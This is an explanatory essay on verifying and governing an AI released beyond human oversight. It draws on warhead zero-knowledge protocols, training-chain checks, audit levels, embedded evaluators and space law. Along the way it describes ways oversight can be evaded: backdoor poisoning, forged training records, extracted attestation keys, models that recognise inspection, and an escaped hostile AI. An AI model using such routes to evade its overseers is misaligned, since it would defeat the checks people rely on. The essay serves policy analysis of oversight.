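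Experts also expect AI to advance faster than the public does. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups' forecasts and found that they matched in only 9% of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The two groups may therefore have different systems in mind when they answer questions about trust. When Pew Research Center asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% mentioned robots and science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents. When people answer questions about trust in AI, few are probably picturing a system that acts on its own.

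### Autonomous and irreversible uses

People are more cautious about machines that could escape human control. About eight in ten US adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Taken literally, that would rule out releasing AI beyond human oversight. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to choose this answer, and about as many gave the same priority to protecting workers.

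In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. El Balad reports that 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful systems until people could assess their safety, and another 47% wanted to slow it. Yet 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

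The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2025, and 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. In late 2020, Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and 61% opposed their use in war. A group that wants to ban such weapons commissioned that survey. Both advocacy groups had an interest in the results, but the findings are consistent with those of pollsters who did not.

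Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a similar attitude, based on online surveys in July 2026. The researchers did not choose participants at random, so they reweighted the answers to match the US population.

None of these surveys included a question about releasing a system that nobody could correct or recall, or about sending one to another star. The closest questions were about human control in general, or about a weapon whose makers could still withdraw it between battles. For a question to be useful, respondents would have to be told that the decision is permanent and who would bear the harm, and many of them would be hearing of the idea for the first time.

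### Measured trust and consent

Surveys measure how much people trust a government or company, not whether it deserves that trust. The gap between Singapore's 81% and the United States' 31% does not show that Singapore's government regulates AI better. High trust may come from good publicity, and people may distrust a careful company because they confuse it with its rivals. Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans became more confident in AI companies and Democrats became less confident. Both groups were judging the same companies, so the companies' conduct alone is unlikely to explain both changes.

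Trust, even when well-founded, is not the same as consent. A patient may trust her surgeon completely and still refuse an operation, or agree to one despite her doubts because she needs it. Someone who uses a chatbot has agreed only to a service she can stop using, not to the release of a permanent system, and she could not agree to that on behalf of her neighbours. Half of US adults do not use chatbots, and no survey can include people born after a probe leaves.

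Public attitudes are still relevant. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) treats people's perceptions of government AI as a critical factor in its legitimacy and effectiveness. Legitimacy can mean that people accept a decision, or that whoever made it had the right to do so. Surveys measure acceptance fairly directly. They are also relevant to the right to decide, because a builder that claims to act for humanity has a weaker claim if most people object.

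Public opposition to releasing a system that cannot be recalled is a stronger reason to wait than public support is to go ahead, because people can end a mistaken delay once they learn more, but they cannot undo a mistaken release. This holds even if, as a critic could argue, the public may object out of ignorance, just as people in 1900 might have voted against aircraft. The exception is when waiting would itself cause a loss that nobody could reverse.

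## Verification between parties who do not trust each other

People can properly judge a proposed release only if someone other than the builder can check the builder's claims about the system. But a builder may have good reasons not to show outsiders everything, since anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar conflict for decades. They want to confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads, while the country wants to keep the warhead design secret.

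### Recognising a warhead without seeing inside it

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed weapons, which inspectors can count by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explained in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that warheads in storage would need new methods. A country could cheat by dismantling fake warheads and keeping its real ones in a secret reserve. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaking secrets had prevented any practical use of warhead authentication for more than 50 years.

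To check that an object is a real warhead, inspectors can look for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the object with a template, a warhead they already accept as genuine. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency chose attributes for a joint project that ran from 1996 to 2002. Glaser and colleagues pointed out that an owner who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which fakes will pass. A template is harder to imitate, but the comparison requires measurements that would reveal the warhead's design.

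Engineers tried to solve this with information barriers, which are automated devices that measure the object, analyse the data internally and show only a green or red light. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes how the inspectors might extract the secret data from such a device, or the owner might alter it so that harmless objects look like warheads. The owner usually keeps the device between inspections and so has time to tamper with it.

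Britain and Norway worked on this problem together from 2007 and jointly developed an information barrier. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegians played the owners of a nuclear weapon and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, the reverse of their real positions. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The main lesson was that both sides have to trust the measuring equipment, and neither can trust a device that the other has supplied or has been alone with. Joint design lets both sides study the plans. To help check that the device matches those plans, inspectors can randomly pick one of several identical units for the measurement and take another apart.

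### A measurement that contains no secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all, so in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) they adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their earlier paper explains the method with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If both buckets hold 3,167, the bags matched, but Bob cannot tell whether each bag held 40 marbles or 400. If Alice had put unequal numbers in one pair of buckets,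 Bob would have had a nine in ten chance of catching it.

For a warhead, the marbles become neutrons that pass through the object and register in detectors behind it. The inspection works as follows:

1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have reason to think genuine, for example one from a missile on active duty.
2. The two sides agree on a total count for each detector, say 1,000. If the genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons register at some point, the owner secretly preloads the detector for that point with 700.
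3. The owner presents one preloaded set of detectors for the reference warhead and one for the object under test. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind which.
4. Both sides watch the neutron source, each with its own instrument, to make sure that it delivers the agreed dose.
5. They count. If both objects are genuine, every detector shows about 1,000, the same as if no object had been there, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design.

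Suppose the object is a hoax that lets 400 neutrons through at the same point. With a preload of 700, the detector shows 1,100. The owner could prepare a special preload of 600 for the hoax, but half the time the inspectors will put it behind the reference warhead, where it shows 900. Glaser (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. (The exact figure for five is 1 − 1/2⁵, or about 97%.)

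Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, extended the calculation to *n* objects, of which one is the reference. If all the others are hoaxes and a mismatch escapes notice with probability β, the owner gets away with it with a probability of at most

1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*).

With ten objects and β at 10%, this is 19%, and repeating the test reduces it further.

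Philippe and colleagues also tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood. Their seven detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, so they had no electronics to hack. When the cubes matched the reference pattern, the counts varied around the agreed total of about 1,200 as chance would predict. Three altered patterns produced differences that chance would almost never produce. A fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, produced a difference of a size that would occur by chance 1.3% of the time. The researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such small changes. They used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the experiment supports the principle but does not show that the method would work on a warhead.

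### Why an AI has no reference warhead

Comparing two AI systems is much easier than comparing two warheads. A computer can calculate a cryptographic hash of a file, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Two sets of weights with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes, so their owners can compare hashes without showing anyone the weights.

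But a match is useful only if people already know that one of the two is what it should be. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) makes this point about warheads, where every measurement depends on the template being authentic. Inspectors can take a plausible template from one of a country's missiles, because the country is unlikely to arm them with fakes. No AI is known to behave well without oversight, so there is nothing to compare a new one with.

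Outsiders therefore have to rely on attributes instead, such as scores on safety tests. A builder who knows the tests has the same advantage as a warhead's owner who knows the thresholds. Unlike a warhead, an AI may also recognise that it is being inspected.

The inspectors' random choice carries over to AI, since a builder can commit to its records before it learns which ones outsiders will check. Zero-knowledge proofs carry over too. A builder could use one to show that secret weights produced a particular answer, but not that a system has good intentions, because nobody can state that property precisely enough. Outsiders can therefore hope to verify where a system came from, but they have to judge by other means whether it is fit to release.

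### The chain from data to launch

To connect a builder's account with the system that finally leaves, outsiders have to check five links.

| Link | What a dishonest builder could do | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add material that it has not declared | Fingerprint the data before training and inspect random samples |
| Training run | Depart from the declared method | Repeat random parts of the training, or require a mathematical proof |
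| Final weights | Show inspectors one model and keep another | Compare fingerprints, and check that answers come from those weights |
| Hardware | Use computers that misreport what they run | Require signed reports from the chips, and take samples apart |
| Launched copy | Alter the system after inspection | Check the fingerprint again, then seal and guard the system |

Fingerprinting works on data of any size, and software companies use it every day. It shows that the builder has not changed the data since committing to it, but not that the data is harmless. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues needed only 250 planted documents to give models with up to 13 billion parameters a simple backdoor. If a builder hid 250 such documents among a billion, inspectors who read a million at random would have about a 22% chance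 of seeing at least one, and they would still have to recognise it.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) proposes a method for verifying the training run. The builder saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. Inspectors then choose some intervals, repeat the training, and check whether they get nearly the same weights. They have to accept small differences because computers round numbers differently. Other researchers later exploited this tolerance to forge records with less computation than honest training requires.

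Random checks can also miss brief tampering. If a builder tampers with 1% of the intervals, inspectors who repeat 300 of them have a 95% chance of catching at least one that was altered. If it tampers with only one interval out of 10,000, they must repeat 9,500 to have the same chance. Even brief training can change a model considerably, as Chen and colleagues' repair of an early Claude model showed.

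*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a way to stop the builder from choosing the random numbers used in training. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues depended on that choice. Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on small language models such as GPT-2.

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let inspectors verify a training run without repeating any of it or seeing the data. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built a system for this in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). An outsider could check its proofs in about a tenth of a second, but the builder needed around 15 minutes to prove one step of training for a network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a million steps would take more than 28 years, and Llama 3.3 70B has 7,000 times as many parameters as that network.

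Researchers can now prove that an answer came from particular weights for larger models than before. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. An agent that works for days makes a vast number of such calculations, so inspectors could check only a few of them this way.

Many companies already use hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key installed by the manufacturer to sign a report on the software it is running. Cloud customers rely on it to protect their data from whoever runs the servers. Inspectors would face an owner with more time and more reason to attack the machines than a cloud provider has. In October 2025, researchers attached a device costing less than $1,000 between the processors and memory of Intel and AMD servers and extracted secret keys. In some cases these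 included the keys that sign attestation reports, which an owner could use to forge a report.

To check the launched copy, inspectors could borrow from the warhead protocol. They might ask for ten flight computers, choose one at random to fly and dismantle the others. They would calculate the fingerprint on their own equipment, because a builder's computer could display the expected answer no matter what it contained. Published weights are simple to check, since anyone who downloads the file can do it. For a probe, the check is no longer valid once the system learns something or accepts an update, because its weights then stop matching the fingerprint.

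Suppose each link has a 99% probability of being sound after inspection, and the links are independent. The whole chain is then sound with a probability of

0.99⁵ ≈ 95%.

To raise confidence in the whole chain to 99.9%, inspectors would need to be 99.98% sure of each of its five links. If four links were perfect and the fifth only 80% reliable, the chain would be 80% reliable, and a dishonest builder would attack the weak link. Confidence in the chain also limits what people can conclude from testing the model. If examiners are 90% confident that the system they studied is safe, and 95% confident that it is the one on board, they can be only about 86% confident of launching a safe system.

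### Levels of assurance

Outsiders need access to a company's records, computers and staff to make these checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much an audit can establish.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually weeks; they question several versions of a model and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
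| AAL-2 | Months; they see some model internals and many records, and interview staff | Negligence and favourably selected results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; they can examine every model and decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; they also make surprise inspections and test the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

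Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They put proofs of training at AAL-3 and hardware attestation at AAL-4, and judged in January 2026 that neither level was yet feasible. They thought that with large investments, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Their rough cost estimates ranged from $300,000 for the cheapest AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the highest levels, amounts that a company worth hundreds of billions could easily afford.

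Releasing a system beyond oversight seems to call for AAL-4, since Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Yet even an AAL-4 audit would describe only the system as it was at release. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to go out of date within days or weeks as systems change, and an AAL-4 audit is supposed to catch violations before they do significant harm, but after such a release nobody can renew the audit or catch violations early. An AAL-3 audit of a completely honest company could also miss weaknesses in alignment techniques that nobody in the industry knows about.

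### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Evaluators who work inside a company for months can follow up suspicions in ways that visitors testing a finished model can't.

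OpenAI had already tried this idea when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. The review found several new weaknesses. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and that the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not say what it had removed.

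The builders still had considerable influence over the new arrangements. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles that OpenAI published on 22 September, including time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws that criminals could exploit, but it also lets a company announce the problem and the solution together. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

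On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) detail the tasks, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's part.

| Assessor | Task | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
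| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Check whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms improve on those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

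Critics compared the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who have not been approved. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can often veto individual members of the assessors' teams. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

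Apollo's assessment is roughly comparable to AAL-2 because it lasts for months and includes internal records and interviews, though it covers selected models rather than the whole company. An assessment like this can find mistakes that an honest builder has missed, but it protects much less against a builder that is hiding something, because that builder could leave the relevant employee off the approved list.

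Outside evaluation can still produce unwelcome findings. According to NPR, a METR report in early November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but they also approved which private information METR could publish.

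### The White House Accord and audit laws

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump presented a one-page accord that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia had signed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. The accord may therefore have encouraged outside assessment, although OpenAI made its September promise before the signing.

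In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required yearly independent audits of the most advanced models. In September 2026 he signed two bills on independent verification organisations, groups that a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. CNBC reports that one bill sets up a framework for these organisations and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would use such organisations nationally. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Californian bills, which may mean that they value outside scrutiny or that they expect the rules to be easy to follow.

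Under the European Union's AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU's voluntary code of practice also asks companies to have outsiders evaluate the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. A regulator that can demand access does not depend on the builder's goodwill, but it still needs people who can interpret what they find.

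### Who checks the auditors

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded to the collapse by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which would use government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies and, from AAL-3 upwards, that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor.

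Outside evaluators differ in whether they take payment from the companies they examine. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic pays directly for evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator's size also matters, and METR is far smaller than the companies it examines. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months but employed fewer than 50 full-time staff.

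Somebody has to check the inspectors, and somebody would have to check the accreditation board as well, so the chain of checks could go on forever. Brundage and colleagues address this at AAL-4 with several separately chosen teams that have no shared dependencies, and with rewards for whistleblowers. But extra teams help little if they share a source of error, as separately written versions of a program can. If they all rely on records that the builder selected, the same omission could mislead every team.

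### Whether rival states could accept one result

A system released beyond oversight could affect every country, so its builder's government would have to persuade rivals as well as its own citizens. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly with an agreement between the United States and China in mind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions on governing advanced AI. One, which the paper leaves unanswered, is how governments could monitor the computers they know about during a halt to development.

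The British and Norwegian lesson about equipment would matter even more between enemies. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so China would have to trust signatures from American-designed hardware. In July 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building in any backdoor. An American inspector would have similar doubts about a Chinese chip.

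Cryptographers have found a way around part of this problem. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a protocol in which countries commit to secret records of their warheads and later prove that the records comply with a treaty. The protocol combines two hash functions, so each country can rely on the one it trusts. Two governments could fingerprint an AI's weights in the same way. As in the neutron experiment, each side could also measure with its own instruments and compare results.

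Both governments might then agree on which weights were on board and still disagree about whether to launch them. Each would want to test the system for hidden loyalties to the other, but a rival with full access to the weights could steal the model. The governments could run the tests in a building that both sides guard, on computers chosen at random from a shared supply. These tests would have the same weaknesses as tests run elsewhere, and a government that found no hidden loyalty might still suspect one.

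Agreement would also require a common standard. Two governments can define a genuine warhead by pointing to one, but they would have to negotiate what a released AI should do, and they disagree about much of what people should do. Other countries would have no inspectors present. A planned version of the warhead protocol would let any agreed number of a treaty's members help enforce it, but countries outside the treaty would still have to trust the members.

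## Rules for deciding on and policing a release

Even if rival governments agreed on exactly what a probe's computer contained, someone would still have to decide whether to launch it. After launch, nobody could catch the probe to enforce a rule against it. Rules can therefore control who may approve a release, or builders can put limits into the system. Governments have not written a law for AI systems that nobody can oversee, but existing treaties cover anything that leaves the Earth.

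### What space law already requires

In the 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies as well. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allowed companies but made governments responsible for them. Five of the treaty's articles are relevant to a release (United Nations, 2002).

| Article | What a country must or may do | Difficulty with a system beyond oversight |
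|---|---|---|
| VI | Give companies' activities "authorization and continuing supervision" | The country learns what the system did too late to correct it |
| VII | Pay for damage that its space objects cause to other countries | The damage may come thousands of years later |
| VIII | Keep jurisdiction and control over objects on its register | Legal control does not let anyone stop the machine |
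| IX | Consult others before an activity that could harmfully interfere with theirs | The duty protects the activities of treaty members, not later generations |
| XVI | Leave the treaty, with a year's notice | A country could withdraw and then launch |

The word "continuing" in Article VI is the hardest to apply. A government could supervise a rover on Mars, despite the delay, by reading its reports and sending new orders. It could not supervise a probe at another star this way. On a strict reading, a country is never allowed to authorise such a launch, because it could not provide the supervision the article requires. On a looser reading, it would be enough to inspect the probe thoroughly before launch and pay attention to whatever it sends home.

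Practice so far favours the looser reading, though only for harmless machines. NASA last heard from Pioneer 10 in January 2003, and the spacecraft is still travelling away from the Sun. Nobody treats this as a breach, because a dead spacecraft does nothing that needs supervising. A probe that mines asteroids and builds factories would do things that need supervising. A government might argue that it supervises such a probe through a second machine on board, but no court has decided whether a machine can perform a government's duty.

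The Liability Convention, in force since 1972, adds detail to Article VII. A launching country must pay for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight even if it did nothing wrong. For damage elsewhere, the victim must prove fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had asked for. Both countries still existed and could identify the wreckage. A claim over an AI's conduct in space would be harder to win, because the launching country could argue that the system learned the behaviour long after a careful inspection.

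The convention covers a space object and its component parts, but a self-replicating probe's offspring might contain no part that came from Earth. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, building an object on a celestial body does not change who owns it, which suggests that the offspring would belong to the parent's owner. It is unclear whether the launching country would also have to pay for any damage they cause.

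A government can authorise only what it knows about. In April 2019 the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive long periods without water. The foundation that supplied them had not told the lander's operators. A company may also launch without permission. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator refused to approve them. The regulator later made Swarm pay $900,000, but the satellites stayed in orbit.

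In *AI Space Race Regulations Required*, Tricco and Leaua observe that existing rules do not address AI in space and that there is little political will for a new treaty. They want the United Nations committee on outer space to write guidelines instead. These would at least give national licensing offices the same questions to ask, but a country that wanted to launch could ignore the guidelines.

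Space law requires permission, so a builder could need a licence to send a model to the Moon. The builder could publish the model's weights without a licence, even if that put the model permanently on a million computers. In 2024 a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, considered whether to restrict the publication of powerful models' weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act, rather than restrict publication immediately.

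### Messages to the stars

People have argued about a similar decision for half a century. In November 1974 Frank Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. The British Astronomer Royal, Martin Ryle, protested that revealing humanity's location could be dangerous, but the message had already been sent and could not be recalled.

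Drake's target was so distant that the message was mainly symbolic, but later senders chose closer targets. In 2015 more than two dozen scientists and others, including David Brin and Elon Musk, signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent another message. In October 2017 a group led by the psychologist Douglas Vakoch nevertheless sent messages towards Luyten's Star, which is about 12 light-years away, so a reply could arrive in the 2040s.

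Vakoch has argued that any civilisation able to travel here could already detect Earth's radio and television signals, so a deliberate message adds little danger. This resembles the argument that published weights do harm only to the extent that they let people do more than they already could. Critics answer that a focused beam is much easier to detect than ordinary broadcasts. Neither side can test its view safely. In 1989, scientists who search for alien signals adopted principles that call for international consultation before anyone replies to one. The principles are voluntary and do not cover messages sent when there is no signal to answer.

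The dispute shows what happens when any of several groups can act for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose ten groups could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

All ten may be sincere and fairly careful. The decision simply falls to whichever group is most optimistic.

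If all ten had to agree, they would almost never release a dangerous system, but they would also block most safe ones. If each group has a 20% chance of wrongly opposing a safe release, all ten would approve it only 11% of the time. With a rule that seven of the ten must agree, a safe system would pass about 88% of the time, and a dangerous one less than once in 10 million. That last figure isn't credible, because it assumes the groups judge independently. Ten governments that read the same misleading audit could all make the same mistake.

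A vote among today's governments would also leave out most of the people it affects. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) imagines that in 1700 England signed a treaty with the other great powers, giving them parts of Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy outside the Earth. He thinks the treaty would have no legitimacy today, because the signatories could not speak for later generations and did not understand what they were giving away. The same objections apply to a decision to launch now.

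### Refusing full autonomy

One possible rule is never to release a system that nobody can stop. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people rises as they give an agent more control. They recommended keeping some human control over every agent.

A false alarm in June 1980 shows what such control can do. A faulty computer chip made American warning displays show large numbers of incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers compared the displays with satellite and radar data, found no sign of an attack and stood the crews down. A machine with authority to retaliate might have made the same comparison, but only if its builders had thought to include it.

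The case for refusal is strongest where people can get most of the benefit another way. For example, a narrow Explorer probe could survey another star without the general intelligence that would make it hard to predict. The case is weaker where human control is slow or careless, or where a machine has to act within seconds to prevent harm. A ban must also define clearly what it covers. The wording of most bans would allow an agent that a person could stop in principle but that nobody watches, even though such an agent is beyond oversight.

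### Waiting, and what it costs

Waiting keeps the option of launching later, and people could use the time to find flaws that are slow to appear. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warns in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* about failures that become obvious only when it is too late to correct them. He was talking about superintelligence on Earth, but the warning also applies to a probe with a hidden aim.

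Delay would also give people time to find mistakes in their own values. *The most important thing we'll ever do* points out that almost every past society committed serious moral wrongs, such as slavery, and that settling space could copy today's errors on an enormous scale. A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* preferred experience to reflection alone, and suggested increasing people's resources tenfold, studying what goes wrong, and repeating this within the solar system before anyone leaves it. People would then know more about the failures they needed to prevent in places too far away for anyone to help.

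Against this, the universe is expanding, and some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If people had surrounded the Sun with energy collectors, about six hours of its output could power all the launches. A civilisation could thus commit itself to a plan for all those galaxies in a single day, long before the first probe reported how the plan was working.

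The loss from waiting is large in absolute terms but tiny as a proportion. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts the farthest place that people could ever affect about 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of delay shortens that radius by about one light-year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about

3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion.

On average, fewer than one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 4 billion galaxies would move out of reach each year. We would lose about one part in 55 million by delaying a century, and about 0.02% by delaying a million years.

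Bostrom concluded in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that someone who wants the future to contain as much happiness as possible should accept a delay of more than 10 million years if it lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. People who care mainly about the present generation, few of whom would live to see any result, have even less reason to hurry an interstellar launch. They may have more reason to hurry AI on Earth, where it could cure diseases, but a ban on launches would not delay that work.

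The more serious risk is that someone careless may go first. *How to make the future better* argues that whoever seizes unclaimed resources within the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that armies, police forces and companies might keep their friendly AI systems on Earth because settling space was not their job. A hostile AI that escaped could then take the resources in space unopposed and use them against the Earth. These dangers are a good reason to guard the solar system, but doing so does not require sending anything to other stars.

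Suppose that launching now carries a 10% risk of disaster, and a century of further work would reduce this to 1%. Suppose also that each year of waiting brings a 0.2% chance that a careless rival launches first, with a 50% risk of disaster. Over the century, the chance of a careless launch is about 18%, so the total risk from waiting is

0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1% ≈ 10%.

The careful builder would gain almost nothing by waiting. If an agreement halved the yearly chance of a careless launch, the total would fall to about 6%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the value of a delay depends much more on rivals than on receding galaxies.

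The careful builder's probes could overtake a rival's, but they would have to travel much farther to do so if the rival's were already moving at close to the speed of light. If the rival's probes travel at half the speed of light and the careful builder's follow a century later at 80%, they catch up after about 130 light-years. If the rival's travel at 99% and the followers at 99.9%, they catch up after about 11,000 light-years, and the rival will have settled many stars by then.

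Agreements to wait also tend to break down, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues about slowing AI development. The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. Cheating also gets easier as technology improves, because a project that once needed a huge data centre may eventually need only a small one. *Introducing Plan A* therefore recommends using any pause within a few decades. Large launch systems would be easier to detect than computers, so an agreement about probes might last longer, but nobody has experience of one that lasted even a century.

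### A nightwatchman on every probe

If people are going to launch probes eventually, they could send the overseer with them. In August 2026 Forethought, the research institute where Tom Davidson works, published *A nightwatchman on every probe*. The paper proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a few universal prohibitions. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, a government that protects people's rights and does little else.

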